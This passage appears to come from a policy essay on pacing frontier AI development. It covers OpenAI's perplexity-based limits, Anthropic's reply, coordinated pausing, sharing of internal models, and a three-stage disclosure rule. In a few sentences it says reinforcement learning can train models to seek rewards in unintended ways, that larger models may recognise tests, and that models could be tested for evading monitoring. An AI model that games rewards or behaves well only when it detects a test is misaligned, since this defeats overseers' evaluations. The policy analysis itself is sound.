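The scores do not show rivals exactly where OpenAI stands, because Pachocki measured them on the company's internal code, and no other developer can run its models on the same text. Microsoft's AI chief also said that scores from different labs are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is a serious flaw if the scores are used to set a common limit, but it may be an advantage for disclosure, since rivals can see whether a company is speeding up without learning who is ahead. Companies trying to pace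 themselves need to know each other's speed, while in the one-time models the harm comes from learning that the race is close.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

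The main difficulty is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. It can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers:

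| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in capability despite almost equal losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

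Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, and it is visible in OpenAI's own curve. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Disclosures under a law that required only perplexity would have shown almost no progress during the years when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

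Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. A company under a limit might make its loss look high by choosing test text that its model predicts badly, or by saving some kinds of data for later stages of training. A company that used the same number to impress investors would try to make its loss look low. An outside evaluator with a secret set of test texts could prevent some of this, but would have to keep the texts out of every company's training data.

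A limit on loss could make models less safe. Companies that could not improve their pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can train a model to seek rewards in ways its developers did not intend. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's recent automated tests, larger models showed less misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that pushed companies toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning might therefore make misaligned behavior more common. Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at recognizing tests, so part of the improvement may not be real.

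Kaplan wants to replace a single limit with a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures for models that outsiders cannot use. Several measures are harder to game than one. A company could publish the results of its monitoring tests but report how much AI is speeding up its research only to the regulator, since that figure is more likely to frighten a rival.

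Within two weeks of OpenAI publishing sensitive figures about its progress, Anthropic published its own, including a large jump in capability in its unreleased November model. This is a small piece of evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another's. It is too early to tell whether the exchange also made anyone hurry, and neither company has said that it changed its plans because of what the other published.

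### Agreements between rivals

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how developers could stop together when one of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model. Each developer would test its frontier models for such capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, do the same with similar models, restrict access to any already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be told about the failure and take the same steps. They would all resume once they had analyzed the capability and put adequate safeguards in place.

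The notice in this scheme is a milestone announcement because it tells rivals that a company has built a model with a dangerous capability. But the rivals have to stop too, so they cannot use the news to catch up. The paper describes four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or the law. Other developers could hear of a failure directly from the company, from a public announcement, or through a third party.

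A public announcement would most benefit a developer outside the scheme, which would learn that the capability was possible and that its competitors had just stopped. A shared auditor who told only the participants would reduce this danger. The scheme also needs a definition of a "similar" model, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. A company with a weak model would have a strong incentive to claim that its own was different.

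OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 resembled the first half of this scheme, but no rule required other companies to stop work on similar models.

Antitrust law is a major obstacle to such agreements. In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to hold back products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply. Courts can also treat an exchange of future plans as evidence of such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that passing notices through a third party could avoid some of these problems.

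A legal duty to disclose would largely avoid the antitrust risks of an agreement between companies, because each company would report to the regulator and obey its decisions without making a deal with its rivals. The law would have to limit what the regulator passed on to other companies, since a monthly digest of everyone's training plans would help them coordinate on much more than safety. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal as one that labs could adopt individually. That is probably safer legally than a joint pact, but each company would have to trust the others to keep a promise that nobody enforces.

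### Sharing internal models

A proposal called internal model transparency would go much further than requiring a notice. A company that started using a new model internally would have to let researchers at competing companies use it too. The aim is to remove the advantage a company gets from automating its own research.

Suppose one company has the best coding model and a second has the best data for training a scientific model. Normally, the first can use its coding model to improve its scientific research and overtake the second. If both can use the coding model, the second stays ahead in science because it has better data. The first company then has less reason to automate research, because its rivals would share the benefit. Some companies might prefer to spend their money elsewhere and wait for others to build the coding models.

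If a developer had to give rivals the same model that its own staff use, companies that fell behind would have less reason to speed up, since they would have the leader's tools. Inspectors would have the fairly simple job of checking that the rivals' model is the same as the staff's. Competitors' safety teams could also find faults that the developer had missed.

In the short term, though, the rule would probably speed up AI development by bringing trailing companies back into the race. It would also leave leading companies closer together, which is often more dangerous in the one-time models. A company could also serve rivals a weakened version or charge them a prohibitive price. Companies would still want to build strong coding models because customers pay a lot for them.

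The rule resembles full publication of research, which slows labs down in Gan's model, but companies would share much less. They would keep their training methods and data secret, so they could still compete for an advantage in both. The result could be the unfortunate middle case, in which rivals move faster and the contest continues.

The rule could also penalize developers for being cautious. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. The rule would have required Anthropic to give researchers at every major competitor access to the model as soon as its own staff began using it, even if it doubted those companies' security. Giving access only to licensed evaluators would keep most of the benefit for safety testing without giving rivals a better research tool.

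### One rule worked through the four links

A disclosure rule could have three stages. A company that crosses a threshold would report to a regulator within 30 days. A public summary would follow 90 days after the crossing. Before the company scales up further, the regulator would have to accept its safety case for the next step.

Suppose the threshold is the point at which AI does most of a company's research from high-level instructions. An evaluator inside the company decides when it has been reached, so that managers cannot delay the measurement. Company A crosses the threshold on March 1. It must report this by March 31, and the public summary appears on May 30. Company B, its closest rival, is on course to cross on July 1.

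| | No duty | Immediate public announcement | Three-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B learns that A has crossed | When A chooses to say so or releases a product, or through a leak | March 1 | May 30, unless the news leaks |
| Time B then has before its own crossing | Unknown | Four months | One month |
| A can keep scaling up | Yes | Yes | Only with an accepted safety case |
| B saves time by skipping tests | Yes | Yes | Much less, because its own safety case will need them |
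| The public learns | When A chooses, or through a leak | March 1 | May 30 |

An immediate announcement gives B four months to react. If B had planned two months of testing before crossing the threshold, it could skip the testing and cross at the beginning of May. B would also know that A was free to use its new research ability at once, so it would expect the gap to widen.

Under the three-stage rule, B hears the news when it is only a month from the threshold and has little testing left to cut. It also learns that A needed a safety case before going further. If B skips tests to reach the threshold sooner, it will have to run many of them afterward to get its own safety case accepted, so it would gain very little by hurrying. The rule's main advantage is that it weakens the incentive to skip tests, and it would do so even if the news leaked on the first day.

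The delay protects less against a company that is further behind. If B were a year from the threshold, it would still have nine months after the summary to cut corners, and it would not need a safety case until it crossed the threshold. A law could address this by adding lower thresholds with lighter requirements, but that would mean more reports and more work for the regulator.

Secrecy might not last 90 days. Employees and investors would notice if A stopped preparing its next training run, and rivals would hear from them. A publicly traded company may also have to tell its shareholders about a delay that affects its business, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. Legislators would need to settle how the confidential period fits with securities law. Otherwise rivals could read in a financial filing what the regulator was keeping secret, while officials and employees who knew about it held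 information that could move the share price.

The rule also needs a careful definition of scaling up. If it meant only a larger training run, A could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning or better algorithms, and Anthropic's figures on computing power show how much a company can gain that way. A broader definition would cover training any model expected to score clearly higher on a capability index. The evaluator inside the company would then have to judge before training began whether a model was likely to do so, and that judgment could easily be disputed.

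Slow reviews could create a new problem. If the regulator took six months to review A's safety case, B would cross the threshold while A was still waiting. The two companies would then be level and know it, which is the worst situation in the one-time models. Here it might instead encourage both to do safety work quickly and well, since the first company to produce a convincing safety case would be the first to move on. That depends on the regulator rejecting weak arguments, because otherwise the companies would compete to write the thinnest document that would pass.

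For companies trying to pace each other, a 90-day delay is worse than an immediate announcement but may be better than no duty to disclose. One of the Anthropic models that METR examined had gone more than three months without a release, so rivals would have learned about it sooner from a summary after 90 days than from a product. During the delay, the regulator would have to notice and stop any company that was pulling ahead, because rivals could not. If the regulator lacked the staff or authority to do that, the delay would leave the public and competitors uninformed for three months with little benefit.

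The regulator could shorten the public delay for a threshold once several companies have passed it, because those companies have less to learn from the next notice. It could keep the full delay for the threshold above it.
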